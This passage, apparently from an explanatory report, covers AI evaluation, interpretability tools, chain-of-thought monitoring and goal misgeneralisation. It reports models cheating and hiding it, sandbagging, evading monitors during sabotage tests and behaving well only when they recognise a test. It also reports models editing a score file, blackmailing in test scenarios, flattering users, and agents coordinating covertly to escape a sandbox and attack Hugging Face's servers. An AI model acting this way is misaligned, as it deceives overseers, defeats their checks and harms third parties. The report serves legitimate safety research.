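A test also cannot measure improvement beyond its maximum score. In figures from OpenAI that Willison collected, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where Sol scored 78.5 per cent, and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, where Sol scored 30.3 per cent. ExploitBench therefore cannot distinguish Astra from a much stronger model, though ExploitGym can still measure improvement.

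Anthropic faced a similar decision with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated cyberattacks and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. AISI notes that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner cybersecurity tasks. Mythos Preview finished one of the simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

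The results are much stronger evidence that both versions can complete the attack than that the later one is better at it, because ten attempts each are very few. If someone divided nine successes and eleven failures at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least three successes, the size of the rise from 3 to 6, about 37 per cent of the time.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities and, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check the training data, but the account is plausible, because someone who can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. If it is correct, a developer cannot rely on a list of the abilities it meant to produce when deciding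 which dangerous ones to test for.

However, testing did reveal this ability in time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's tests, reports a "striking leap" in many scores, and concern about the model's abilities contributed to the decision not to release it to the public. The model solved every problem in Cybench, an older set of cybersecurity problems, at the first attempt. This made the test useless for comparing it with later models, but the result still clearly showed that the model could be dangerous.

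### Models that recognise tests

A model's ability to recognise a test is a bigger problem for measurements of how it tends to behave than for measurements of what it can do. The model may behave better because it knows it is being tested, but that knowledge does not help it solve an equation it does not understand. The two kinds of measurement overlap when a test checks whether a model would carry out a harmful action.

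METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. It also saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour. Because these faults were obvious, METR concluded that OpenAI would probably notice worse ones. METR could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether they have, since that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

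OpenAI has since reported such an improvement. After some of its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra in none. Astra may well keep to its limits better, but a model that keeps to them only when it notices a test could produce the same result. Reading Astra's reasoning would help to distinguish between these explanations. But *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that OpenAI says this was not intentional.

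A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which would make a low score even weaker evidence that it cannot do something.

Monitoring a model over weeks of real work can reveal behaviour that a short test misses. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, examined Anthropic's own account of the risks. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before it allowed staff to use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but it acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in internal use that it was monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic describes the final model as greatly improved.

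### From tests to real work

People who think testing is enough can point to how much of it now happens. The leading laboratories test their models before release, publish the results, and sometimes let outsiders look closely. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received the final model, a version that OpenAI called "railfree", and access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

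Tests are also good at showing where one model is stronger than another. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index, so a fault in any one test affects the result less. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These scores would help a company choose a model to write code, even if nobody could explain how either model works.

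Tests give a developer limited evidence of how much of its own programmers' work a model can do. OpenAI has tried to measure this on its own staff's research. In *Research acceleration*, its update from November 2026, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

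Even METR's strictest figure for Sol, 11.3 hours, is well above what these results suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using this kind of evidence, that tests and the forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a score is a lower bound only for the tasks in the test and doesn't guarantee similar performance on messier work. METR itself has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

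But the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR's human experts come to each task with little background, like a new employee, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer a day or more. This difference probably explains some of the gap that Naam describes.

METR has tried to narrow the gap by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Progress on some tasks is still exponential, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an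 account from MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

Better access does not always give a clear answer either. Earlier in November, METR completed an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had shown it a great deal of internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the most important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what to conclude from it.

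Testers are also short of time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and it skips some models. Zvi's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November, less than three months after Astra's release. For each new version, testers have to find out again which prompts, tools and settings produce its best work.

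## How far can the inner workings be read?

A failed test shows that a model got something wrong, but not why. Researchers who can see the model's internal numbers can sometimes find the reason and then check it by changing those numbers and running the model again. Superposition means they rarely get far by studying one neuron at a time, so their first step is to separate the overlapping concepts.

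### Separating the concepts

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler neural network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let *x* be the list of activations in one layer at one point in a text. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list of strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

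*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, meaning a pattern of values across the neurons with a fixed overall size, and each direction is a candidate feature. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the strengths, to make this quantity as small as possible over a great many texts:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part is large when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second is large when many features are active, so it pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from only a few. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much the second part counts.

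The earlier network with two neurons and three concepts shows why the second part matters. Its pair of values for debt was (−½, ½√3). Suppose the autoencoder has found the directions for rain, debt and music. Strengths of 0, 1 and 0 rebuild the pair exactly. But the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 2 and 1 rebuild it just as well, as do 5, 6 and 5. The totals are 1, 4 and 16, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the first set, which is also the one a person would read correctly, as debt without rain or music.

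The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If debt alone is present, with a true strength of 1, and the autoencoder assigns it strength *f*, the quantity to minimise is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder assigns a strength of 0.9. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduces a variant designed to reduce such distortions.

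Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. When there are millions of features, they have another AI model write the labels. According to Amodei, some of the features Anthropic found are subtle, such as one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent.

Researchers guess a feature's label from examples, then test the guess by changing the feature's strength. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature affected the model's output and didn't just accompany text about the bridge.

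### From Dallas to Austin

Features show which concepts are active, but not how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They worked in five steps:

1. They trained a relative of the autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's neurons with 30 million features instead.
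2. For each prompt, they added correction terms to make up the difference between this replacement and the real model. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size shows how much the features leave out.
3. They copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, and held them fixed.
4. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
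5. They went back to the real model, suppressed or added features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The fourth step holds the attention patterns fixed, so one feature's direct contribution to another is just the first feature's strength multiplied by the strength of the connection between them.

Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers then intervened in the real model:

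| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals. |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change. |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital. |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento". |

The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland. The swap is the most convincing of these checks, because damaging the model could produce many wrong answers but would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning in two steps while also using a remembered association.

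*ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers have found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company. In both cases people interpreted the graphs by hand. *ADAG* describes an attempt to automate the grouping and labelling, which would matter a great deal if a model contains millions of circuits, as Amodei expects.

The method also works on a question with higher stakes. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a prompt that Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model, about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. The model was asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of the dangerous pregnancy condition pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which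 fits its second-choice diagnosis, a biliary disorder. But these were textbook symptoms, and a doctor would want to know whether the method works on an unclear case.

Transluce used the same kind of check to confirm why a model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.8, by suppressing activations linked to dates and Bible verses. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a user describes a similar repair. Llama had said that there were no r's in "berry". Its most active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model counted two. This is one user's anecdote, but both cases show that the model had taken a symbol in the wrong sense, which a test score could not show. Both repairs used neurons, so individual neurons are sometimes informative enough to be useful.

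### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, but Lindsey and colleagues found that predicting a word can involve preparing for a later one. They gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features influenced words in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme.

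The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases, and usually changed the rest of the line to fit. In one poem, the line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This shows that "predicting the next word" describes the model's task but little of its method, and that researchers can discover some of that method. It does not refute Bender's view that the model lacks understanding.

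### How the model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One path dealt with rough sizes. On it, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits, and features for a 6 and a 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

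The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school. But when they traced the computation behind the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying.

The model appears to have learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating people's descriptions of their own methods in its training data, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right number. Nothing in that process makes the explanation match the method, so the false account need not be an attempt to deceive. It is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn how a model works by asking it.

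The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active outside ordinary sums, in one case where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic and was not memorised for one kind of question. The researchers left it to future work to explain how the model recognised that a citation called for addition.

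### How much the method covers

The researchers acknowledge that they chose to present these examples because they were successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the findings capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The list of known features is incomplete too. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had identified at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, though nobody knows the true total. This makes negative results hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it planned.

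Holding attention fixed causes another gap. When the model completed a sentence about the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to work by changing which earlier words the model attended to, which the graph could not show. In a later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series, the company's researchers extended the graphs to cover some of these computations, but they say many questions about attention remain open.

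The checks also have weaknesses. The researchers' method of intervening forced some of the effects on intermediate features to agree with the graph, whatever the real model was doing, so they treat changes in the final output as the most important evidence. Some interventions also pushed features far beyond their normal strength. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times normal, and a model altered that much may behave in ways it never would otherwise.

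### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

If features are real parts of a model's computation, they ought to help with practical jobs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are much simpler. A probe computes

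score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

from the activations *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and researchers fit the weights to examples that they have already marked as harmful or harmless. It requires no theory about the model's concepts. The probes did better, and they were cheap. Partly because of this result, the team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Scaling them up to larger models had earlier been one of the Google DeepMind team's two main goals.

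*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that promising results had misled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They also say they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

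These studies mostly tested whether sparse autoencoders could find something that researchers already knew how to describe. A probe needs labeled examples, so it cannot find a fault that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders might still be better for finding such faults, but only if the features they find are the model's own.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. An autoencoder can rebuild activations well and still find the wrong features. In the example with three concepts, the directions opposite to rain, debt and music could also rebuild every concept, since the opposites of rain and music add up to debt. The sparsity penalty would count against that solution because it needs two features for each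 concept instead of one. In a large model, however, nobody knows the true features, so nobody can check whether the autoencoder has found them. Artificial data may differ from real activations, so the 9 per cent is not an estimate for Claude, but the result does make it risky to treat a list of 30 million features as a partial inventory of the model's concepts.

None of this undermines the Dallas result, which depends on the change in the model's answer, not on the features being the only correct ones. Google DeepMind has also continued to release such tools, including Gemma Scope 2, a collection for studying its open Gemma models. The collection is meant to help outside safety researchers understand complex behaviour.

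### Words the model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different approach. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They called their tool the Jacobian lens. To build it, they calculated how a slight change to the activations *h* in a middle layer would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

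*J* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*

The average matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to use a word with the effects of that particular text. To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own last step, which converts the final layer into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens give a short list of words. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these words don't need to be labeled.

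When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

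They also reported that, on 50 questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step for another produced the answer matching the new step 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the swaps worked only because the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8", they swapped the answers directly. That worked only at later layers than swapping the intermediate step, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

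Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The full paper reports more mixed results. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 worked (40 per cent). Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101 (53 per cent). Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or the lens used to read the model merely fails to detect them.

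About 25 of the patterns the lens reads are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Some tasks still depend heavily on them. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text, across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a sentence and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage. The model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text.

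This resembles the neuroscience theory from which the paper takes the term "global workspace". In that theory, the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. For someone inspecting a model, the steps of deliberate reasoning may be easier to find than expected, but the lens could entirely miss a fault in the other nine-tenths of the model's activity.

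Researchers have used the lens to find evidence that ordinary tests miss. When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a version of its blackmail scenario, the model did not threaten anyone, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model began writing. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The most natural explanation is that it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. But suppressing the patterns might also have disturbed its judgement in other ways, so the experiment does not show how often it would blackmail someone if it believed the situation was real.

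A second example is from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes the word as a sign of what the model intended, but people also use "manipulation" for honest work with data, so the edit itself is clearer evidence here than the word.

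Some of this evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. But the lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool that only approximates the structure they are looking for.

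### Reading the chain of thought

Removing these patterns did much less harm on school mathematics problems when Sonnet 4.5 could write out its steps. The researchers attribute this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If they are right, the chain of thought offers a second, much easier way to see what a model is doing, because anyone can read it.

It is useful only if the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers call this faithfulness, and a common way to test it is to plant a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. So

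faithfulness = (switches that mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that when hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model mentioned the hints in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time on average. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the average was 39 per cent. In most cases, then, someone reading the chain of thought would not have learned what had changed the answer.

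These rates may understate how useful the chain of thought is. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing out its steps. On a long task that it cannot do silently, the model has to write out some of the work. But GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon without a chain of thought suggests that quite substantial work no longer has to be written out.

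OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought says and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to perform below its ability, it could do so without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

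OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and took this as a reason for confidence in monitoring. According to Forkast, OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra, so the earlier finding did not hold for the later model.

OpenAI stresses that these findings came mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the monitors that raise these flags read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, so if Astra's reasoning is less revealing, some of the drop could come from weaker monitoring.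 OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

The cause of the decline is disputed. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might also have made its reasoning less transparent. Mills notes that OpenAI disputes this. Some researchers fear that later models will do more of their reasoning in internal layers, where no one can read it as text. If so, developers would depend more on tools like the Jacobian lens.

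### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic has made progress since then. In 2025 its researchers were tracing one prompt at a time and got a satisfying account of about a quarter of them. A year later they had a tool that produces readable words for any prompt, and had used it to show that a model's good behaviour in a test may have depended on recognising the test.

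The published evidence still falls well short of the goal. In the swap experiments, researchers succeeded 70 per cent of the time at changing an intermediate step, but they knew which concept to look for, so that figure does not measure the chance of finding an unknown fault. An auditor would have to notice a suspicious word among thousands of readouts, decide whether it meant anything, and also consider problems that do not correspond to any single word.

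Anthropic's wording is also less demanding than it may sound, because a company could meet the target and still release a model with a serious problem that it had not found. If a model has ten problems and a tool has a 70 per cent chance of detecting each one independently, the chance of detecting most of them (six or more) is about 85 per cent, but the chance of detecting all ten is only about 3 per cent.

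Checking whether Anthropic has met the target would also require knowing how many problems a model has, including undetected ones. Researchers can instead plant problems in a model and measure how often auditors find them. That detection rate would apply to problems that arise by accident in training only if those are about as easy to find.

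## Do developers know what goals a model has learned?

Researchers who plant a problem in a model know what an auditor should find, but nobody knows this for an ordinary model. Developers know roughly what they want, such as a chatbot that gives sound advice, and they know the training objective, such as getting high ratings from people for its answers. They have to infer the learned goal from the model's behavior or its internal numbers.

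Developers might foresee reward hacking by thinking harder about the score. But a model can also learn the wrong goal when the score is right, if pursuing that goal earned the same points during training as pursuing the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this by experiment, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a small neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the training objective was exactly what the designers wanted. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

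After the agent became good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It had kept its skill in the new levels but was using it to move right.

| Learned goal | Points when the coin is at the right-hand end | Points when the coin is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
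| Get the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 10 | 0, unless the agent runs into the coin on the way |

Training took place entirely in the middle column, where the two goals earn the same points. The update rule depends only on points, so it did not favor either goal. Which one the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to pick up. A developer could have watched nearly perfect play on a million training levels without getting any evidence about which goal the agent had learned.

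Even a test on new levels can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59 per cent of levels after the researchers moved it. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent's score is less of a success than it looks. The researchers thought the small difference might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

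The fault is easy to fix once someone knows about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that always goes right still hits a misplaced coin more than half the time, it loses less than 1 per cent of its points by ignoring the coin in those levels, yet that was enough to change what it learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

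To make this repair, a developer has to think of the two goals that training has failed to separate. That is simple with one coin and one direction, but Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment with a less predictable outcome. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the researchers had to run the test to find out. A language model's training leaves far more such questions open, and nobody has a list of them.

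### The update that flattered

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle. The update was meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

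The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results and user trial over its expert testers and finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later, it could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

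OpenAI says that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the fault. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that training scores an answer as

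*R* = (1 − *w*)*Q* + *wT*

where *Q* is the main signal, *T* is users' approval, and *w* is the weight on approval. A candid answer has *Q* = 0.8 and *T* = 0.5. A flattering one has *Q* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.9. The flattering answer wins as soon as *w* is greater than one third. If one change shifts a weight of 0.2 towards approval, the candid answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size brings *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

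OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account does not mention retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. The explanation is still plausible, and it describes a fault in the training objective. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a model that behaves badly but scores well because the reward was wrong from one that scores badly because it is pursuing a different goal. GPT-4o seems to have learned roughly what its new reward favoured. OpenAI designed that reward but did not know what the model would learn from it until people used the model.

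Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, so developers are bound to discover them late. The paper describes a way to have reasoning models look for these failures in users' responses.

### Blackmail in a test

Anthropic discovered through its own fictional scenario that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail someone. The Claude 4 models were the first that the company assessed for such faults during training. Fortune (2025) reported the blackmail result in May, when Anthropic released the model. In Anthropic's later research, the blackmail rate was as high as 96 per cent.

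Anthropic had expected its safety training to prevent this. That training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations in which people rated the model's answers, and it had been enough while people mainly used Claude to chat. In the scenario, however, Claude was acting as an agent with access to a company's email.

When Anthropic began to investigate, it did not know where the behaviour came from. Its *Teaching Claude why*, published the following year, sets out the two main hypotheses. The later stages of training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model might have picked it up in pre-training and the later stages had failed to remove it. Researchers ran a reduced version of the later training on a smaller model. The rate of bad behaviour dropped only slightly and then levelled off, which suggested that this training did little to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the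 second hypothesis is largely right. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the company has also named "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving" as a source of the behaviour.

The experiment supports the claim about weak safety training better than the claim about evil AI in stories. To test the claim about stories directly, Anthropic would have to remove such text from the training data and train a new model from scratch. In one experiment, it added documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that training text can change the behaviour, but not that stories about evil AI caused it.

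Other attempts to correct bad behaviour had an outcome similar to the CoinRun result. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of it resisting temptation in scenarios very similar to the test, bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by using examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Anthropic preferred these examples because they were so unlike the test, since a model that passes after training on near-copies of the test may have learned only how to behave in similar scenarios.

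Anthropic believes this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on invented scenarios brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from those in its training.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. The score is hard to interpret because models may recognise that the scenario is fictional, and Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens suggested that Sonnet 4.5 did. In Anthropic research quoted by Willison, Opus 4 threatened blackmail far more often when it had written in its reasoning that the situation was real. Anthropic also acknowledged in the quoted passage that its artificial prompts placed many important facts right next to each other, which seldom happens in real life. Such situations may therefore be rarer than the test suggests,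 but a model that believed it was in one might behave worse than its score indicates.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It expected each agent to work alone, without internet access, on a single task, which was to break into a program and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Instead, agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

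Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to its records, and they spent six days on its premises.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm over activity on its internal systems, and on 20 July its investigators connected that activity to the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of the company's teams had seen an agent posting messages and getting onto the internet. The people who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

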